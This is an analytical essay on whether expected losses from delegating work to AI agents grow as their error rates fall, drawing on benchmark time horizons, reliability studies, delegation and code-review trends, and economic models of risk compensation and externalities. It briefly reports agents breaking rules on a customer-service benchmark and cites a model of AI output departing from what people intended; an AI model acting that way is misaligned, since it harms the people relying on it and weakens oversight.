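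METR's data do not support that reading. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same curve arises if every task has a constant hazard rate and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and half have a hazard of 1 per hour. On average, 36% of runs fail in the first hour, 25% of the survivors fail in the second, and 17% of those remaining fail in the third. The failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks, even though no task has become safer. GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others, which suggests that these differences in difficulty are large.

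The halving times hold despite this criticism, because they use the curve only to predict how often an agent will fail on a new task of a given length, and that prediction doesn't depend on why the curve has its shape. But the criticism does invalidate the advice about when to check.

Running the same task repeatedly can partly separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent's runs on any one task will tend to agree. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records. The results suggested a hazard that rises with length for all five of the most capable models in the older dataset, and for three of the five with enough data in the newer one. The finding is fragile because it disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer dataset when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. It also holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no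 harder than the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that requirement and found that it did not hold. Each task was a chain of simple sums, with the numbers supplied in lists and each sum using the previous answer. The 24-step task was identical to the first half of the 48-step task. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. In a later experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop with tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

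Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, its failure rate returned to roughly that of a short task. Splitting the work therefore helped, contrary to the literal reading of k, but only because someone had verified the halfway value. These were two small models doing arithmetic, and larger agents working on software may behave differently.

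### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The human completion times it uses also come from people new to the project, so an 8-hour horizon does not match a day's work by an experienced employee.

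*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that METR's trend implied for comparable models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap applied throughout and k were 0.6, the failure rate on short tasks would be about eight times what the benchmark suggests. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from general capability scores and the companies' tasks differed from METR's.

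A constant gap between benchmark and real-work performance would leave the halving time unchanged, since it multiplies the error rate by the same factor every year. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. If so, errors in real work are falling more slowly than the benchmark implies, though the OpenAI evidence covers only four months at one company.

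### Accuracy and reliability

An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are predictable. To measure this separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months to mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after discarding 24 that contained mistakes.

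Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. From these runs they computed twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
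| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Outcome consistency shows how the metrics differ from accuracy. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it. If the agent succeeds four times in five, the score is only 0.36.

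Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the request.

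These findings bear more on the propagation probability than on the error rate, which still falls as accuracy rises on a fixed set of tasks. Recent models were better calibrated, so answers they gave with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, a reviewer who checks only the answers an agent is unsure about would miss many of its errors. Princeton University, where the researchers work, suggests in its summary of the study that developers have not yet made consistency or the ability to recognize failures an explicit goal.

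The safety results were more encouraging. Rule-breaking fell, as described earlier, and severe breaches on τ-bench were rare. But 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 attempts per model. If runs were independent, a severe breach with a 1-in-200 chance per attempt would not appear in about half of such tests.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, and that they tested only one software setup for each, so another might give different results. A language model judged the breaches and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Where they could, they set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

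Every model was considerably more accurate on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, which includes the faulty ones, because a wrong answer key causes correct work to be marked as an error. As agents improve, these wrongly marked failures make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a benchmark's error rate can level off while the agent's own errors are still falling.

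## How fast the stakes handed to AI are growing

METR's data suggest that the error rate on tasks of fixed length halves about every seven months if k is 0.6. Yearly losses still rise if the average stakes per task multiplied by the number of tasks doubles faster than that. Stakes are harder to measure than errors, because nobody records how large the loss would have been if each delegated decision had gone wrong. Researchers have instead measured what the work is worth, what AI agents can do, how much work people give them and how closely people check it. Most of these measurements cover coding, and several come from companies that sell AI.

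### The price of the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to tracking the average stake over time. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, with prices calibrated against real job postings. The average estimate rose by 27% over the period.

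People also used the agent for different things. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. Prices rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. All three increases exceed the overall increase of 27%, so either prices for other work rose less or the mix shifted towards cheaper tasks.

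Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them to compare tasks over time, not as literal dollar values. The larger problem is that a freelance price reflects the labour a job takes, while the stake is the loss if the job goes wrong. The two are similar when a failure only means redoing the work, but otherwise they can differ enormously. A freelancer might charge $5,000 for a prototype that the client can throw away, and $50 to change a setting in a payment system that handles millions. Knight Capital lost $440 million because of faulty software, an amount unrelated to what the software had cost to write.

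The move towards operating software could therefore matter more than the rise in prices. Suppose an error in a session spent operating software does ten times as much damage as an error in any other session. The increase in such sessions from 14% to 21% of the total would raise the average stake by 28%, even if no type of session became riskier. The tenfold ratio is invented, but freelance prices would reflect little of such an effect.

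### What agents can do

An agent that can only read files can do less direct damage than one that can delete them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools that let AI agents work with other software. Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for such tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

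To estimate stakes, Stein matched the tools to occupations and used an American survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances and reputation. Most of the tools that take actions belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools than the general pattern would predict. The number of servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

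That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment tools seem to have spread along with other tools, which suggests more high-stakes use but not a higher average stake.

The stakes of an occupation don't always match the stakes of what a tool does in it. The medical tools in the collection could process images but not authorise prescriptions. General-purpose tools are even harder to classify, because an agent that controls a web browser can use it to order a book or empty a bank account. The share of downloads going to general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50%. However, downloads count installations, not uses, and about 90% were for software and IT work, so the figures are weak evidence about other fields.

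For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, from agents that its customers had built on its models. Its model Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. A typical Claude Code session involves about 40 actions. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 27% of sessions would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, including financial trades, were real or simulated. The 0.8% comes from a single sample, so it does not measure growth.

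### How much work people delegate

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more developers were also contributing, the company's total rose 3.1-fold, doubling about every 8.3 months. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

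Reverts, which undo earlier changes, give a rough count of errors that got through. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests but rose in number. He et al. estimated that greater use of AI was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests, which implies a 22% fall in the share of reverts. If the company-wide share fell by the same amount, the total number of reverts rose about 2.4-fold.

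This is a measured case of errors becoming rarer per decision but more numerous overall. It does not show that losses rose, because a revert may undo a change that caused anything from a misplaced button to a serious outage. Revert counts also exclude defects that nobody noticed. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage. They also expect the growth in output to be near the upper end of what companies achieve, because this company set no limit on spending on AI tools.

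Delegation is spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had 5 million weekly users in June 2026, more than six times as many as when its desktop app launched in February. Knowledge workers were adopting it more than three times as fast as developers. Each person may also have been using it more. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that more than 60% of users ran several tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April.

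A sixfold rise in Codex users in four months means doubling about every six weeks. That pace reflects a launch and can't last, because within a year and a half Codex would have more users than there are people. The usage index that Trout and colleagues built for 2023 to 2025, which doubled every 5.6 months, is a better guide to sustained growth. One of its components, business spending on access to AI models, grew 25-fold over the two years.

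### How closely people check the work

Weaker checking makes an AI's errors more likely to propagate. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or its user interrupted it. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They then shortened somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday to more routine projects.

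The median stretch stayed around 45 seconds throughout. Longer stretches give mistakes more time to compound, but only about one in a thousand was this long. Running time also depends on the model's speed, so a faster agent could take more unsupervised steps in less time.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to replace approval in advance with supervision during the work. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Supervision during the work can stop a bad edit before the software is released, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

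These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, not different dates. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Many new users joining could also lower the overall rate of automatic approval even while each person's rate was rising.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the sampled tool calls from customers' agents. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. If complex tasks also have higher stakes, multiplying the average probability that an error propagates by the average stake would understate the expected loss.

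Evidence from outside coding suggests the opposite. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Users exchanged 1.53 times as many messages with Claude in work typical of the best-paid third of occupations as in work typical of the lowest-paid third, so they were more involved in the work that was presumably worth more.

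The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People who move their writing to Claude Code might therefore check it less, even if they write the same things. These figures are snapshots, so they don't show how quickly people are moving.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of software pull requests that no person reviewed nearly tripled over time, from 11% to 32%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review grew from about 19% to 84%, but He and colleagues did not measure how many errors those reviews caught.

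The decline in human attention extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had left on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI. AI authorship therefore can't explain the whole decline, although some changes in the second group may have involved AI that left no trace. Reviewers might also have commented less because they had less to criticise.

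Checking does not always decline as agents improve, and some businesses may be becoming more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of surveyed organisations using autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question combines current practice with plans.

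### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use, but they argue that the worst ones are becoming more costly. They support this with only a few cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect larger losses in 2026, including from wrongful-death suits that they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

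These amounts are not comparable, because the first was a court-ordered payment, the second is an allegation and the last are guesses about future settlements. Most of the cases concern what chatbots and search tools told people, not decisions that agents carried out. Settlement size also depends partly on how much money the defendant has.

Even comparable figures for the largest losses could be misleading, because the worst of many incidents tends to be worse than the worst of a few. Suppose incidents were independent, their typical severity did not change, and their number rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025, as Trout and colleagues' index did. The costliest incident from 2023 and 2025 combined would still have had a 79% chance (3.77/4.77) of occurring in 2025.

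A proper test would need the cost of every incident, large and small, for several years. Insurers would have trouble supplying those figures. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, and losses from AI are hard to separate from the other claims on those policies. The worst losses may well be growing, since agents are getting access to more consequential systems, but so far the evidence is anecdotal.

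### Applying the growth condition

A 27% rise in six months means doubling about every 17 months. The error rate halves much faster, about every 7.2 months, so on these figures the expected loss per task is falling if checking stays the same. The expected yearly loss rises only if the number of tasks doubles in less than about 12 months, because 1/7.2 − 1/17.4 is roughly 1/12.

The available measures of volume have grown faster than that. If volume doubled every 5.6 months, as Trout and colleagues' usage index did, the yearly loss would double about every 10 months. If it doubled every 8.3 months, as pull requests at He and colleagues' company did, the yearly loss would double about every 26 months.

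Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. The table shows how quickly volume must double for the yearly loss to rise. The first row uses k = 0.9, the second uses k = 0.6, and the third assumes that errors in real work fall half as fast as in the second.

| Error rate halves every | Stakes constant | Stakes rise 27% in six months | Stakes rise 43% in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
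| 4.8 months | Under 4.8 months | Under 6.6 months | Under 8.1 months |
| 7.2 months | Under 7.2 months | Under 12 months | Under 19 months |
| 14.4 months | Under 14.4 months | Under 82 months | Loss rises even at constant volume |

The 43% is the price rise for building software. With a 27% rise and the fastest improvement in errors, volume growth like that of He and colleagues' company would no longer raise the yearly loss. With the slowest improvement, volume would only have to double about every seven years to raise it.

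The price data may also reflect longer tasks, which are harder for agents. If longer tasks caused the whole 27% rise in prices, the error rate per task would halve every 9.5 months instead of 7.2, and the yearly loss would rise if volume doubled in less than about 21 months. The shift towards operating software could matter even more. If its invented 28% effect came on top of the 27% rise, stakes would double every 8.6 months, and the yearly loss would rise if volume doubled in less than about 44 months.

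Other problems make the estimate too high. The usage index includes computation and spending, both of which rise when people give AI longer or more valuable tasks. Multiplying it by the growth in price therefore counts some of the same growth twice. Much of the usage is also ordinary chat in which nobody delegates a decision.

The three growth rates describe different things. The error rate comes from a benchmark, the price from six months of one coding product, and the volume from either two years of general AI use or a single company. The calculation also assumes the propagation probability is constant, although human review of software has declined.

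The company that He and colleagues studied allows a partial check, because it provides data on both volume and errors. If its error rate had halved every 7.2 months, the share of changes that were reverted would have fallen by almost three-quarters between early 2025 and April 2026, but it declined only slightly. The comparison is imperfect, since people wrote most of the earlier code and the later changes were larger. But if total reverts did rise about 2.4-fold, the average loss from the errors behind them would have had to fall by more than half to keep the company's total losses from growing.

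## Why people delegate more when errors fall, and when that raises losses

People who see an AI system make fewer mistakes have a reason to give it more important work. Stakes and error rates are therefore linked in practice, although the growth condition treats them as separate trends. Whether expected loss rises depends partly on how strongly people respond to better reliability.

### How strongly stakes must respond

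Suppose the average stake varies with the error rate p as p^(−e), where e is an elasticity: a 1% fall in the error rate raises the average stake by about e%. If volume and propagation stay constant:

Expected loss ∝ p × p^(−e) = p^(1 − e)

As errors become rarer, the loss falls if e is below 1 and rises if e is above 1. For example, when the error rate drops tenfold, the loss falls to about a third at e = 0.5 and roughly triples at e = 1.5. In the opening example, the insurer's stakes rose fortyfold as its error rate fell tenfold, which implies an elasticity of 1.6. If volume also responds to the error rate, the yearly loss rises when the elasticities of stakes and volume add up to more than 1.

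These elasticities can't be inferred from the trends in AI use. Freelance prices rose about 0.4% for each 1% fall in METR's implied error rate, but people may have delegated more valuable work for other reasons, such as lower costs or pressure from managers.

Road safety research offers older evidence of risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. In 1982 Gerald Wilde proposed that people keep their risk at a target level, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The best-known case is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules in the United States. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes it as a partial offset, which would mean an elasticity below 1, but Peltzman found that riskier driving had cancelled almost all of the benefit, partly by shifting deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

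Later work suggests that no single elasticity applies everywhere. According to a review by James Hedlund, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), whether risk compensation occurs depends on how visible the safety measure is, how effective it seems, whether people have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. Companies that use AI usually have both motive and control, since they save money by delegating more and choose what to delegate.

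### A model in which losses rise and then fall

The elasticity can't stay constant, because people eventually run out of larger decisions to delegate. A simple model shows what happens as they do.

Delegating a decision brings a fixed benefit b, such as saving an hour's wages. A person knows the error rate p and the stake x of each decision, and delegates when the expected loss, p × x, is less than b. They therefore delegate only decisions with stakes below b/p. Stakes follow a Pareto distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large. The smallest stake is 1 and the tail exponent is 2, so the share of decisions with a stake above x is 1/x².

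The person delegates nothing until p falls below b. After that, they delegate a share 1 − (p/b)² of the candidate decisions, meaning all those they could delegate. The expected loss per candidate decision is p × x, averaged over all candidates and counting only the delegated ones:

Expected loss = ∫ p × x × (2/x³) dx, from x = 1 to x = b/p, = 2p(1 − p/b)

The expected loss rises as p falls from b to b/2, then declines towards zero as p falls further. For example, if b = 0.1 and one unit is $1,000, delegating a decision saves $100 and the smallest stake is $1,000.

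| Error rate | Largest stake delegated | Share delegated | Expected loss per candidate | Savings minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 8% | $1,250 | 36% | $32 | $4 |
| 5% | $2,000 | 75% | $50 | $25 |
| 2.5% | $4,000 | 94% | $37.50 | $56.25 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 99% | $18 | $81 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | 99.99% | $2 | $98 |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% raises the expected loss from zero to $50, but halving it again lowers the loss. The combined elasticity of volume and stakes is p/(b − p), which is 4 at an error rate of 8%, 1 at 5% and 0.11 at 1%. At 1%, the person already delegates 99% of candidates, so few remain to be added.

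As errors become rarer, the expected loss rises and then falls, and this pattern does not depend on the exact distribution of stakes. With a tail exponent of 1.5, which makes large stakes more common, the loss peaks at an error rate of 4.4% instead of 5%. The assumption that the benefit is fixed matters more. If delegating saved 10% of the stake instead of $100, the person would delegate nothing at error rates above 10% and everything at lower rates. The expected loss would jump from zero to $200 as the error rate fell below 10%, and would then fall in proportion to the error rate.

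The model also assumes a fixed pool of candidates. If better systems create new decisions to delegate, the total loss can keep growing even after the loss per candidate has peaked.

### Delegating without knowing the error rate

People rarely know how often a system errs on the particular task in front of them. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies users who know only the average quality of a system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. The system's answers are correct at scattered points and estimated in the gaps between them, with larger errors in longer gaps. Users adopt the system if its average error, weighted by the stakes, is less than the benefit. The highest stake they accept therefore doubles when the average error halves, an elasticity of exactly 1.

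That average is easy to underestimate. Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight is like the 5-metre average, and in Gans's main case users meet twice the squared error it would show. In the delegation model, people who believed the error rate was half its true value would delegate decisions with stakes twice as high as they should, and the peak loss would double to $100.

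Where mistakes are costly, Gans expects organisations to delegate a task only if a pessimistic estimate of the error rate (their best estimate plus a margin for uncertainty) is low enough. If the pessimistic estimate were always twice the true rate, the peak loss in the delegation model would halve to $25.

Organisations that avoid a task out of caution never see the system attempt it, so they may not discover that it has improved. In Gans's model, they gain nothing from such an improvement until they experiment or see progress on similar tasks. Updates in the model never make a system worse at anything, so it may exaggerate the drawbacks of this caution.

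Expected losses can rise even when the system doesn't change. Suppose the true error rate stays at 2.5%, but as an organisation gains experience, its pessimistic estimate of that rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The largest stake the organisation delegates then doubles to $4,000, and its expected loss per candidate rises from $25 to $37.50.

Real users follow neither rule exactly. In the experiments of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people carried beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, updated them too little, and relied on their own confidence as well as the AI's accuracy. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), trust can also collapse after an unexpected error, and monitoring an AI on high-consequence tasks may cost enough to make a person the cheaper choice. These effects would make delegated stakes respond less smoothly to reliability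 than the model implies.

### When a larger loss is a good bargain

A strong objection is that expected loss leaves out the benefits of delegating, which also grow. In the delegation model, savings minus losses equal b(1 − p/b)² per candidate. This net benefit rises whenever the error rate falls, even when losses rise. When errors fall from 10% to 5%, the person loses $50 more but saves $75 more. If they refused to delegate because losses would rise, they would be $25 worse off.

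The objection also applies to agents that can do things their users can't. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the options open to an agent its reach. An agent with wider reach faces different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations its user would never have entered. Users should therefore compare how well they would do on their own problems with how well the agent would do on the problems it would face. Each side's score is the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so a lower score is better.

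In one example, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and can open it or leave it shut. Bob has the same beliefs, goals and decision rule, but he might also face one of two extra boxes that contain only gains. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, so she should delegate to him.

Delegating can be right even when wider reach raises the expected loss. Suppose that instead of the two extra boxes, Bob has one that pays −60, 30 or 60 with equal probability. He opens it because it pays 10 on average. Bob is now wrong 50% of the time and Alice 56%, but his expected loss is 6.92, which is 2.7 times her 2.56. Alice is still right to delegate, because Bob's expected gain is 9.5 and hers is 2.67, which makes his score of −2.58 better than hers.

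This is a sound objection to treating any rise in expected loss as a reason to stop. It is weaker when users don't know what problems an agent will meet. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that wider reach can also make outcomes much worse, and that as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes less useful for learning when to delegate. The objection also depends on the same person receiving the gains and bearing the losses.

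### Comparison with the person who would have decided

Another objection concerns the baseline. If a person would otherwise have made the same decisions, and errors by either are equally likely to take effect, delegation changes the loss by:

Change in loss = volume × stake × (AI error rate − human error rate)

Delegating decisions reduces expected losses when the AI errs less often than the person, and the reduction is larger when volume or stakes are higher. A more reliable AI also reduces expected losses on every decision people have already delegated.

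If the model assumes that people get 2% of decisions wrong, they weigh the benefit of delegating against the extra risk, (p − 2%) × x. As the AI's error rate falls, losses relative to human decisions peak at $50 per candidate at 7% and return to zero at 2%. Below 2%, people delegate everything. At 0.5%, losses are $30 per candidate lower than they would be without AI.

Self-driving taxis support this objection. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million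 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The comparison depends on a fair benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matched human drivers to Waymo's cars by vehicle type, road type and location. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

People can delegate too little when they ignore how often humans make errors at the same task. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service. In September 2023, a study reported that Cruise's cars had 94% fewer at-fault crashes than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors took its robotaxis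 off the road everywhere. A human driver probably would not have made that mistake, and Lehner and Yeo argue that such errors weigh heavily on whoever chose to use the AI.

They illustrate this with invented figures for cancer screening. For every 1,000 patients, AI helps clinicians find 25 cancers they would have missed, and causes them to miss 10 they would have found. Better diagnoses raise the value of the results from 0.18 to 0.40 on the clinic's utility scale. But investigators trace 80% of the misses that the AI caused and only 1% of the cancers it helped find. When blame and credit are included, the clinic's utility with the AI is 0.15, which is lower than the 0.18 it would have without it. The clinic is therefore better off not using the AI, even though its patients would benefit.

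The baseline objection does not cover decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. Humans would have made no errors on these decisions, so the AI's whole expected loss is new. At the crash rates in the independent study, total crashes would rise only if robotaxis created more than about 2.2 new miles for each mile they took over from human drivers. With equal stakes, an AI with a tenth of the human error rate would raise total expected losses only if it made more than nine new decisions for each one it took over. If the new decisions had ten times the stakes, the threshold would fall to 0.9 new decisions for each one taken over.

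The formula also treats each error separately, so it leaves out the possibility that many copies of one model make the same error together. It also omits any loss of the human skill needed to recover from mistakes, which *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) suggests can depend on small differences in early reliance.

### Losses borne by others

The person who delegates may not bear the whole loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI purchasing agent whose mistaken order can hurt suppliers, competitors and workers who never agreed to its use. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

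Suppose the delegator bears only a quarter of each loss. They delegate when p × x/4 is less than b, so 4b replaces b in the formula:

Expected loss = 2p(1 − p/(4b))

With a benefit of $100, delegation begins at an error rate of 40% instead of 10%, and the expected loss peaks at $200 instead of $50. In the table, net gain is the delegator's savings minus everyone's losses, per candidate decision.

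| Error rate | Loss if delegator bears all | Loss if delegator bears a quarter | Net gain if delegator bears all | Net gain if delegator bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $200 | $0 | −$125 |
| 10% | $0 | $150 | $0 | −$56 |
| 5% | $50 | $88 | $25 | $11 |
| 2.5% | $38 | $47 | $56 | $53 |
| 1% | $18 | $20 | $81 | $80 |

When others bear part of the loss, delegation does more harm than good until the error rate falls below about 5.7%, although the delegator gains throughout. In this model, the externality distorts delegation most while systems are mediocre. The distortion nearly disappears at an error rate of 1%, because a delegator who bore the whole loss would also delegate almost everything.

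They can also lead people to delegate to an AI that performs worse than they do. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check it, while the employer bears most of the loss from failure. In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Each failure means a loss of 14 units for the worker and 26 for the employer.

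In one example, a worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors and doing the task takes them effort worth 1 unit. Delegating would save that effort but add 1.4 units of expected failure costs, so the worker does the task. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the added cost falls to 0.7 units and the worker delegates. The failure rate on the task then rises from 25% to 30%, and the employer is 1 unit worse off, even after counting its share of the saved effort. The problem would disappear if the AI became better than the worker at the task.

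The same incentive affects checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) shows that firms spend less on verification when they face less liability, and that this spending falls towards the minimum as liability approaches zero. The paper models AI output that departs from what people intended, but the reasoning also applies to honest mistakes.

For example, suppose each $20 of checking halves the share of errors that take effect. A firm that bears the whole loss keeps checking until the remaining expected loss falls to about $29 per decision. If the AI improves and the expected loss without checking drops from $100 to $50, the firm spends $20 less on checking and the remaining loss is still about $29. Better reliability reduces the remaining loss only once the firm has stopped checking. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss would not check in either case, because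 it starts checking only when the expected loss exceeds about $115.

Firms that do bear large losses may become more careful as AI improves. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company whose more capable AI needs wider access to its data and systems, which makes a cyberattack more damaging. If the company chooses its security spending optimally and potential losses are large enough to justify any, Choi's equations give:

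Deployment = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Let θ be the AI's capability, μ how well the company is organised to use it, and λ the scale of breach losses. When θ is less than λ, the company deploys less AI as capability rises. With λ and μ both at 4, deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 2 when capability reaches 9. The expected breach loss is 4 when capability is 1 or 4, but 12 when it is 9, so deploying less limits the loss only at first. The effect disappears if the company can limit each system's access to what its task requires.

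Choi's model covers attacks rather than mistakes, but a firm would have a similar reason to limit access if wider access made its AI's mistakes more expensive. It would have much less reason if outsiders bore the losses. Whether the law will make firms pay is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from general-purpose AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Insurers could price the risk, but their record is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites some that enforced safety codes and audited their customers, and others that underpriced risk to win business.

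## When a few very large losses dominate the average

The growth condition depends on the average stake, so applying it requires estimating that average. A few dozen past errors are enough if losses are similar in size. But if a few very large losses make up most of the total, a sample that small will probably include none of them, and the average can rise several times over while the typical loss barely changes.

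### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, which described the stakes in the delegation model. If m is the smallest loss:

Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent, α, sets how quickly large losses become rare. Losses above $10 million are 100 times as rare as losses above $1 million if α is 2, but only about 13 times as rare if α is 1.1. When α is above 1:

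Average loss = m × α/(α − 1)

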